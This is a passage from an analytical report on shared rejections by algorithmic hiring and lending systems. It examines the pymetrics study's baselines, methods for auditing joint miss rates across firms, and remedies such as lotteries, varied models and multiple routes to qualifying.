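This is two and a half times the baseline, even though the employers share no vendor or data. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software, where some inputs are harder to process, just as some people here are harder to place.

Larger differences between people could produce the rates observed at pymetrics. If 15% of applicants had an 87.5% chance of rejection at every position and everyone else had a 33.6% chance, independent decisions would leave 9.9% with no recommendation after four applications and 3.9% after ten. The average rejection rate would be 41.7%, almost exactly as observed. The observed rates therefore cannot rule out independent decisions, though this example does not show that the decisions were independent.

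Some of the differences between people could come from the vendor. An applicant who plays badly because of a headache keeps that result with every pymetrics client for 330 days, whereas separate tests on separate days would give her new chances. Someone unsuited to most of the jobs would do badly on any good test. Both kinds of applicant raise the number of people rejected everywhere, but sharing a vendor harms only the first.

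The share of applicants rejected every time also depends on who keeps applying. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of rejection each time, those who are rejected always apply again, up to four times in total, and half of those who get a recommendation stop because they find work. Of 10,000 people, 3,430 make a fourth application, and 256 of them are rejected all four times. That is 7.5%, again well above the 2.6% predicted from the positions' overall rejection rates, even though the applicants are identical and the decisions are independent.

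Several of a person's applications may also have gone to one employer. The employers averaged 11 positions each, and the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. Someone who applied for four analyst jobs at the same bank could have faced the same model four times, and Bommasani and colleagues do not report excluding such cases. If 18% of the people with four applications faced the same model all four times, and all other decisions were independent, about 10% of the whole group would be rejected all four times. Applicants rejected four times by one bank's model would have been shut out of one company, a much smaller harm than being shut out of four.

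### The comparison with fictitious résumés

Bommasani and colleagues support their baseline with data from an experiment on large American companies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 companies and recorded whether the employer responded to each one. Employers responded to about 24% of the applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names.

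The baseline fit these data well. It predicted that 33.3% of applicants with four applications would hear from nobody, and the actual figure was 28.9%. For applicants with 16 applications, it predicted 1.2%, and the actual figure was 1.5%. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the two sets of rates. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised algorithmic screening rather than of hiring in general.

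But the fictitious applicants were designed to be alike. Kline and colleagues gave each one relevant work experience and a local high school, and assigned these details at random. No résumé went to several companies unchanged, so Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as the same applicant if they matched on name, race, sex, age group, degree and a few other traits. The work history could differ between those résumés, so an employer that valued experience would have had no reason to reject the same "person" as its competitors.

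Race did stay the same, but its effect was too small to matter here. If half the applicants have a 25.1% chance of contact and half have a 23.0% chance, as white and Black applicants did, 33.31% hear from none of four employers, compared with 33.27% if everyone had the average chance. Real applicants also differ in experience, skill and how well they interview, and these differences affect all their applications. The experiment removed these differences, so it cannot show how often independent employers would reject the same real people.

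It would also have missed the effect of a shared test, because Kline and colleagues chose answers that would pass whenever a company required a personality test or other assessment. Even if all 108 companies had bought the same assessment, it would have rejected none of these applicants. A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied to employers that use different vendors.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge other differences between the two datasets. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics also screened for senior roles in other countries. Contact from an employer also comes later in the hiring process than a recommendation, and is rarer. As the researchers argue, their baseline adjusts for the different success rates, but it does not adjust for differences between people.

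### How many applications would be enough

Because each model always produces the same output for the same input, Bommasani and colleagues could check how applicants would have fared elsewhere. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with every applicable model and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. No one was rejected by every model, and the fewest recommendations anyone received was 52.

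Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they found everyone who had been scored by at least one of the same models, then listed all the models that had scored those people. The lists averaged 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 that had actually scored them. The researchers then simulated applications by drawing models at random from each list. A person needed 25 applications before the chance of receiving no recommendation fell below 0.1%, whereas the baseline predicted 10.

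The simulation avoids two of the problems with the observed rates. People cannot drop out after a success, and each draw is a different model, so no one applies to the same model twice. The excess over the baseline remained, so neither problem is likely to explain all of it. But the simulation does not remove differences between applicants, because a person who would do badly on any test also does badly in the simulation.

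The results also suggest that complete exclusion, which some researchers call an "algorithmic blackball", is less likely than that phrase implies. If 25 models were drawn at random from all 495, all 25 would reject the least successful applicant only about 6% of the time. But a recommendation only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter, and the advice to send 25 applications would not work if everyone followed it. Applicants averaged 1.24 applications each, so employers would receive about 20 times as many applications for the same number of jobs.

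### Why a better baseline is hard to find

A better baseline would allow some applicants to be harder to place than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* how much the choice of baseline can matter, though they do not discuss pymetrics. They reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, data previously used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. With a baseline that accounted only for each model's accuracy, the models agreed far more than expected. When the baseline also allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

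The better baseline can also hide a real effect. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. These models have a lot in common, but when the researchers analysed them alone, the excess agreement vanished. If every model in the data misjudges the same people, those people appear hard to predict. The excess reappeared when the researchers added other types of model, which classified some of those people correctly.

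They also prove that no set of decisions can settle the matter alone, because for any pattern of agreement, some baseline with independent decisions and enough hidden differences between cases reproduces it exactly. An analyst therefore has to use outside knowledge to decide which differences between cases to treat as real.

Estimating each applicant's difficulty from pymetrics's own decisions would therefore not help, because the estimate could not distinguish being unsuitable for most jobs from being unsuitable according to pymetrics. Distinguishing them requires other information about the same people, such as a different vendor's scores or their later performance at work. Toups and colleagues had such information because people had independently labelled their images, but the hiring data contain nothing similar.

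### Shared rejections and shared errors

Bommasani and colleagues also have no independent measure of applicants' quality or of whether the models pick good employees. Without evidence that the rejected applicants were qualified, nobody can calculate a joint miss rate. This does not affect the finding on adverse impact, because an investigation under US law can begin without that evidence.

The same rejection records can fit very different joint miss rates, depending on which applicants were qualified. In the earlier mixture, 15% of applicants had an 87.5% chance of rejection and the rest had a 33.6% chance. If the 15% were unqualified and everyone else was qualified, the joint miss rate for four applications would be 1.3%. If everyone was qualified, it would be 9.9%.

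The study also covers only one vendor, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that tools that read résumés may behave differently from games. The few published criticisms mostly repeat limits that the researchers had already stated. In the blog post *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study* (2026), the recruiter placementist accepts the finding about individual positions but objects to treating pymetrics as typical of the industry, noting that the study opens with figures about HireVue, a different company with a different product. Lichtenberg reports in the Fortune article *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

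The study also does not compare how often people in different groups are rejected everywhere. The paper and its appendix report adverse impact by race, sex and combinations of the two, but give systemic rejection rates only for all applicants together. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against a joint gap, even the cruder kind that counts rejections instead of misses.

The data could probably support that calculation. About 3.6% of applicants said they were Black, so if they were as likely as others to apply four times, there would be nearly 1,300 Black applicants with four applications, but fewer than 20 with ten. A gap between groups would appear even if the models' decisions were independent, because pymetrics rejected 47.5% of Black applicants' applications and 41.7% of white applicants'. At those pooled rates, independent decisions would lead to four rejections for 5.1%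 of Black applicants and 3.0% of white applicants. Only a larger gap would suggest that the models' rejections overlap more for one group than for the other.

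## What an audit across firms can measure and what could reduce shared errors

To measure a joint gap, an auditor needs to know both what every firm decided about a person and whether that person was qualified. The pymetrics records covered the same people across employers, but nobody knew which of them would have done the jobs well.

### The steps of a joint audit

The auditor first has to recognise the same applicant in different firms' records. Bommasani and colleagues could do this because every pymetrics applicant had a unique ID. For competing lenders, the auditor would have to match records by something like a tax number. If the auditor fails to match a borrower's records, that borrower will look like two people who each applied to one lender.

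The auditor also needs to know each applicant's group, and about 60% of the pymetrics applicants have no race on record. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested how often hiding demographic labels changed which fairness method an audit recommended. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when the audit was repeated on a new random sample with all the labels present. An auditor should therefore report how much the results vary between runs, even if no labels are missing.

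The next step is to set aside the unqualified applicants and count, for each group, how many qualified people each firm refused and how many all of them refused. The separate miss rates help to explain a joint gap. In this invented example, both lenders miss more people in group 0, and their mistakes also overlap more there:

| Share of qualified applicants | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference (points) |
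|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by each lender | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Missed by both, if mistakes were independent | 4% | 1% | 3 |
| Missed by both, as counted | 10% | 2% | 8 |

Separate audits would find the unequal miss rates, which account for 3 points of the 8-point joint gap, but not the greater overlap in group 0, which accounts for the other 5.

Finally, the auditor has to estimate how far chance could have affected the result. If J₀ and J₁ are the joint miss rates and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of qualified people, the standard error of the joint gap is:

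√(J₀(1−J₀)/n₀ + J₁(1−J₁)/n₁)

With 1,000 qualified people in each group and joint miss rates of 10% and 1%, the gap is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 11 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Detecting smaller gaps takes more data. If the joint miss rates were 5.5% and 2.8%, with only 100 qualified people per group, the gap of 2.7 points would be smaller than its standard error of 2.8 points.

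The auditor can compare two groups' joint miss rates without deciding how much overlap would be normal. The auditor needs that baseline only to explain the overlap, for example to attribute it to shared errors rather than to cases that are hard for any model. Jo and colleagues advise auditors to choose several reasonable baselines on theoretical grounds, repeat the analysis with each, and investigate any differences in the results. They did this for 451 language models from a public leaderboard. The models' abilities fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects the models were good at. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the models' agreement was real monoculture.

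### Refused borrowers leave no record of repayment

A lender never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) makes the general point that decision-makers learn how good their choices were only for the people they select. A second lender's records can fill some of the gaps. But if every lender refuses an applicant, no lender has a repayment record for that person, and a joint audit is supposed to count the people refused everywhere.

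Lenders' combined records give only a range for the joint miss rate, because they don't show whether people refused by both lenders would have repaid. In the earlier version of the shared-vendor example with 1,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified applicants per group, 900 people in group 0 repay a loan and both lenders refuse 1,000 others. In group 1, 990 repay and both lenders refuse 820. If none of the people refused by both lenders would have repaid, the joint miss rate is zero in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 53% in group 0 and 45% in group 1. The true rates are 10% in group 0 and 1% in group 1.

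The records can even make the vendor's classifier look perfect. In group 1, each lender refuses 90 people who go on to repay the other lender, so the auditor can see 90 of each lender's 100 misses. In group 0, the lenders refuse the same people, so no one refused by one lender gets a loan from the other. An auditor who counted only visible misses would find a miss rate of about 9% at each lender in group 1 and zero in group 0, even though group 0 is worse off.

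Estimating how many qualified people both lenders refused is similar to estimating how many animals two ecological surveys both missed. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the second lender's ratio of misses to approvals should be the same among qualified people whom the first lender refused as among those it approved. Among the qualified people in group 1 whom the first lender approved, the second missed 90 and approved 810. The second lender also approved 90 whom the first refused, so the estimate of how many both missed is 90 × 90 / 810 = 10, which is correct. The same method gives zero for group 0, where the true number is 100, because it assumes the independence that the audit is meant to test.

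The most direct solution is to lend to some of the refused borrowers and see who repays. If a lender approved a random 100 of the 1,000 people in group 0 whom both lenders had refused, about 10 would repay. The auditor could estimate that about 100 of the 1,000 were qualified, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 160. In a sample of 100 from group 1, only one or two people would repay. The two samples would produce about 190 bad loans, so lenders are unlikely to volunteer. An employer would find it even harder to justify hiring people at random.

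### What an auditor can learn from incomplete records

Other methods avoid some of this cost, but each leaves out part of what a joint audit needs:

| Method | What it reveals | What it assumes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run several firms' models on one labelled test set | Joint miss rates on the test cases | The cases resemble real applicants and have correct labels | An auditor with access to every model |
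| Run a vendor's models on past applicants | Whom its other models would have refused | The applicants would have given each employer the same data | The vendor, or researchers it admits |
| Require firms to disclose shared models | Where identical mistakes are certain or likely | Firms know what their product contains | A regulator |
| Open vendors' records to outsiders | How often real applicants met refusal everywhere | The records identify people and their groups | A regulator, or researchers by agreement |
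| Estimate errors without true labels | Each model's error rates | The models' mistakes are independent | Anyone with three models' decisions on the same cases |

A shared test set comes closest to a full joint audit because it shows which refusals were wrong. Toups and colleagues used this method on commercial systems that recognise speech and faces. In lending, suitable test cases are hard to find. If they are past borrowers whom the vendor's classifier approved, that classifier will appear to have wrongly refused no one. Cases from a lender with much looser standards would be better, though they would still leave out the people that lender refused. If the models use different information, such as credit histories and bank statements, each test case also needs to include all of it.

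Running a vendor's models on past applicants removes the need to match records across firms, because each applicant need only have applied to one. Bommasani and colleagues' simulation worked this way, but it could not show which rejections were mistakes. A vendor could get closer by testing its models on people who already do similar jobs well. A vendor such as pymetrics has data on at least some of these people, because it trained each model on 50 or more of an employer's current staff. If other employers' models for the same kind of job all rejected a good analyst, this would be evidence of a shared miss. With 50 analysts and a joint miss rate of 10%, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the vendor would have to combine data from several employers. The test would also leave out good candidates whom no employer had hired.

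When firms use exactly the same classifier, disclosing this can let a regulator work out their joint miss rate from separate audits. If a regulator knows that both lenders use the vendor's classifier for group 0, and a separate audit shows that it misses 10% of qualified borrowers, the joint miss rate among people who apply to both must also be 10%. If the lenders use the same score with different cutoffs, the joint miss rate equals the miss rate of the more lenient lender. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics' clients used its scores differently, with some dividing applicants into three categories and others into five.

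To make this calculation, the regulator needs to know which model each firm uses for which applicants. The vendor's name is not enough, since one vendor, pymetrics, supplied 555 different models. Even with this disclosure, the regulator would learn little about separately built models that make similar mistakes, such as the two language models from Google and Writer whose wrong answers were almost always the same.

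Vendors' records show what happened to real applicants. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, argue that regulators are in the best position to collect these records, through audits or compulsory reporting, because a firm cannot see whom its competitors refuse. If every employer uses software that rejects people with gaps in their employment history, people who stopped work because of illness or to care for a child may find no job at all, even though each employer may see no harm in the software. Jain and colleagues wanted the EEOC to investigate how often this happens, but the agency has since moved away from enforcing even the existing rules on disparate impact. Researchers need a vendor's consent to see its records. Bommasani and colleagues' access to the pymetrics data ended on 31 December 2025, and they ask policymakers to create new ways for independent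 researchers to get such data.

### Estimating errors without knowing who was qualified

If three classifiers make independent errors, their decisions provide just enough information to measure their accuracy, even when none of the right answers are known. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, count how often each of the eight possible patterns of decisions occurs, from three acceptances to three refusals. Because the eight shares must add up to 100%, they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of applicants who are qualified, and each classifier's accuracy on qualified and on unqualified applicants. The equations have two mirror-image solutions, one of which is correct. It is usually easy to tell which if the classifiers are mostly right.

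The equations also provide a partial check on independence. The share of qualified people in any finite group is a ratio of two whole numbers, but the formula for it contains a square root. If the formula gives an irrational number, the errors cannot have been independent. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues concede that the check has limited practical use. Real classifiers nearly always have slightly correlated errors, so almost all of them would fail the check, and failing it doesn't show how serious the correlation is. Some correlated classifiers also pass, as Corrada-Emmanuel notes in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*.

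That paper's test on census records shows how sensitive the estimates are to correlated errors. Corrada-Emmanuel searched about 100 ways of dividing the personal characteristics between the classifiers, and the correlation between their errors was only about 0.02. Even so, of the 8,208 people whom all three classifiers labelled as employed, the method estimated that 88 were mislabelled, when the true number was 135. Of the 568 people whom all three labelled as not employed, it estimated that 169 were mislabelled, when the true number was 144. Lenders that share a vendor are a much harder case. If two of three lenders always make the same decision, some of the eight patterns never occur and the method cannot be used.

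An auditor who already knows each lender's error rates can learn something about how correlated their errors are from how often the lenders agree. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) gives the equations for two classifiers, but the overlap among qualified applicants and the overlap among unqualified applicants appear in them only as a sum. Suppose two lenders each misjudge 10% of 1,000 qualified applicants and 10% of 1,000 unqualified applicants, and both refuse the same 910 people. Those 910 may be 100 qualified and 810 unqualified people, or 10 qualified and 900 unqualified. The share of qualified applicants refused by both lenders could therefore be 10% or 1%, and an auditor cannot tell which from the lenders' decisions alone.

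### Better models for the group that is served badly

The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to make fewer errors. If the vendor in the two-lender example reduced its miss rate in group 0 from 10% to 5%, that group's joint miss rate would fall to 5%, and people who applied to only one lender would benefit just as much. The joint gap would shrink from 9 points to 4. But both lenders would then fail the equal opportunity test, because they would still miss 10% of qualified borrowers in group 1.

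Hardt and colleagues argue that the equal opportunity test gives firms a reason to improve their classifiers. A lender whose classifier is inaccurate for a group has to approve many of that group's unqualified applicants to keep the miss rate down, and it pays for the resulting defaults. The lender, unlike the applicants, can invest in a better classifier. But a lender that already passes the test may use the extra accuracy to avoid bad loans and leave its miss rate at 10%. The joint miss rate would then stay the same.

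Collecting more data is expensive, but sometimes it is the only way to reduce shared errors. Cohen and colleagues consider a small subgroup of qualified people who are missing from the data that all the firms use. Every model may then reject them, however many models the firms train, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the subgroup, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and 0.7% with 5,000.

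Dividing a fixed amount of data between models can sometimes reduce shared errors. Cohen and colleagues describe a setting in which two models trained on separate halves of the data have a better guarantee against joint errors than one model trained on all of it and used twice. For example, a vendor with 20,000 records on group 0 could train one model on each half and sell the two models to different lenders. The guarantee assumes that some rule of the kind the models can learn would classify everyone correctly, which is unlikely for loan repayment. Each model would also be trained on fewer people, so borrowers who applied to only one lender might be worse off.

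### Choosing among equally accurate models

Firms could keep the same data but choose different models. Researchers call all the models that are about equally accurate on a task a Rashomon set. If these models disagree about individuals, firms could spread their mistakes across different people without losing accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a single shared algorithm makes exclusion more likely, but even people who worry that it does have reason to expect this remedy to help less than it seems to.

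Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested it with records based on patients at a large American hospital, which was choosing people for a programme of extra care. They counted patients as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. In each simulation, a model ranked 1,000 patients and the programme took those at the top. The researchers produced many models of nearly equal accuracy in four ways, and also tried a lottery among patients near the cutoff. These are the results with 250 places and about 320 qualified patients:

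| What varied between selections | Chance that a patient gets the same outcome in two selections | Share of selected patients who were qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics used | 95% | 87.3% |
| Sample of training data | 97% | 87.7% |
| Order of the training data | 99% | 87.7% |
| Small changes to a trained model | 99% | 87.7% |
| Lottery near the cutoff | 94% | 86.9% |
| Any equally good choice of patients | 80% | Same by definition |

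The last row includes every possible group of 250 patients that contains as many qualified people as the models found. A hospital could not identify these groups in advance, because it does not know who will be qualified. Still, the row shows that the models kept choosing much the same patients when many other groups would have served the hospital's purpose equally well.

Depending on how the researchers varied the models, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients were never selected by any of them. A single model would select about 219 of the 320 and miss about 32%. Changing the training data or the characteristics helped much more than reordering the data or adjusting a finished model. But these figures come from dozens or hundreds of selections, and a real applicant who tries three or four firms would benefit far less.

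Jain and colleagues found one likely reason in the information the models used. Among equally sick patients, all the models gave Black patients lower scores than white patients, even though none of them used race. Switching to another of these models would not help a patient whom they all underrate. A separate audit of any one model could still find this bias, because every model has it.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

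Firms that share a model can still make different decisions if they decide some cases at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson propose giving some places to the highest-scoring applicants and awarding the rest by a lottery among people close to the cutoff, with better chances for higher scores. They keep the clearest cases out of the lottery because of an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker. He argues that if one patient is almost certain to survive with a treatment and another is almost certain to die anyway, it would be unfair for the second patient to win the treatment in a lottery.

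Suppose three employers use the same ranking of 1,000 applicants, and each has 250 interviews to offer. Without a lottery, they all interview the same 250 people, and the other 750 get no interview. With a lottery, each employer interviews the top 125 and draws the other 125 at random from the next 250 people, who for simplicity have equal chances. Each of those 250 people has a one in eight chance of losing all three draws, so about 31 of them get no interview. Together with the 625 people ranked too low for the lottery, about 656 applicants get none.

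About 109 people who would have had no interview now get at least one, while about 16 who would have had three get none. The employers must hold separate draws, since a vendor that ran one draw for all its clients would again leave 750 people without an interview. The lottery also does not help a good candidate whom the shared model ranks 900th. If the number of jobs stays the same, the lottery gives more people a chance at a job without increasing the number hired.

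Jain, Creel and Wilson ran simulations in which a quarter of applicants were selected. With more than two decision-makers, well-chosen lotteries could reduce the share of applicants rejected by all of them by more than 20%, while the share of good choices fell by about 2 percentage points. They also used records of unemployed people in Switzerland to simulate choosing whom to help find work. Without a lottery, about 63% of those selected would remain unemployed for at least a year, which made them the group the programme was meant to reach. Awarding half the places by lottery among people near the cutoff reduced this share by 0.8 percentage points.

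A lottery among people the models disagree about can reduce performance less than one among people near the cutoff. Jain, Creel and Wilson trained 11 models on different samples of the Swiss data. They gave a place to everyone selected by all the models, then held a lottery for the remaining places among people selected by only some. With one type of model, this decided 32% of the places by chance and reduced performance by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size near the cutoff. They could measure these losses because they used only people who had received no help, whose later unemployment was on record. Lenders have no repayment record for applicants they refuse, but a lottery would start to create one by approving some applicants just below the cutoff.

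Jain, Creel and Wilson would not use lotteries everywhere. A criminal court, for example, has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, not share out a limited number of acquittals. They also argue that human inconsistency is no substitute for deliberate lotteries. Two recruiters who often disagree can still have the same prejudices, in which case the same groups will still lose out.

### More than one way to qualify

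A lottery gives a misjudged applicant another chance but adds no new information about them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* recommends offering people different ways to show that they are qualified. It builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of bottlenecks, which are narrow points that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is harder to get around. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck may need widening even if the test that creates it is accurate.

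They do not think the number of vendors or algorithms matters in itself. In one of their thought experiments, a single algorithm decides everyone's prospects but rejects a different 1% of people each year, so nearly everyone has several chances. A society with a hundred different algorithms that all favoured the same few people would be much worse. A regulator who followed this argument would count the people who have no chance of being accepted, rather than require firms to buy from different vendors.

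One employer might judge applicants by a work sample and another by their experience, and both might let applicants explain a gap in their employment. In the earlier example of lenders that know only whether a credit history is long or short, 10% of a group's qualified borrowers had short histories, and every lender refused them. If one lender also accepted proof of regular rent payments, and half of these borrowers could provide it, the joint miss rate would fall to 5%. That lender would have to collect the new information and check that it predicts repayment. *Algorithmic Pluralism* makes a philosophical case for such changes but does not measure their effects.

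A person could also review applicants whom several firms have refused. In the shared-vendor example, both lenders refuse 1,000 people in group 0, of whom 100 are qualified, and 820 in group 1, of whom 10 are qualified. If a reviewer approves 70% of the qualified people and 10% of the others, the joint miss rate falls from 10% to 3% in group 0 and from 1% to 0.3% in group 1, and the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 2.7. But the reviewer has to read 1,820 files and approves 171 people who will not repay along with 77 who will.

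The reviewer may also do worse than this. In Toups and colleagues' study of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than two models' did. A reviewer who sees only the information that misled the classifier has little reason to reach a different answer, so the applicant should be able to add something new. Someone must also know that several firms have refused the same person. If the firms could see those refusals, they might treat them as a reason to refuse again.
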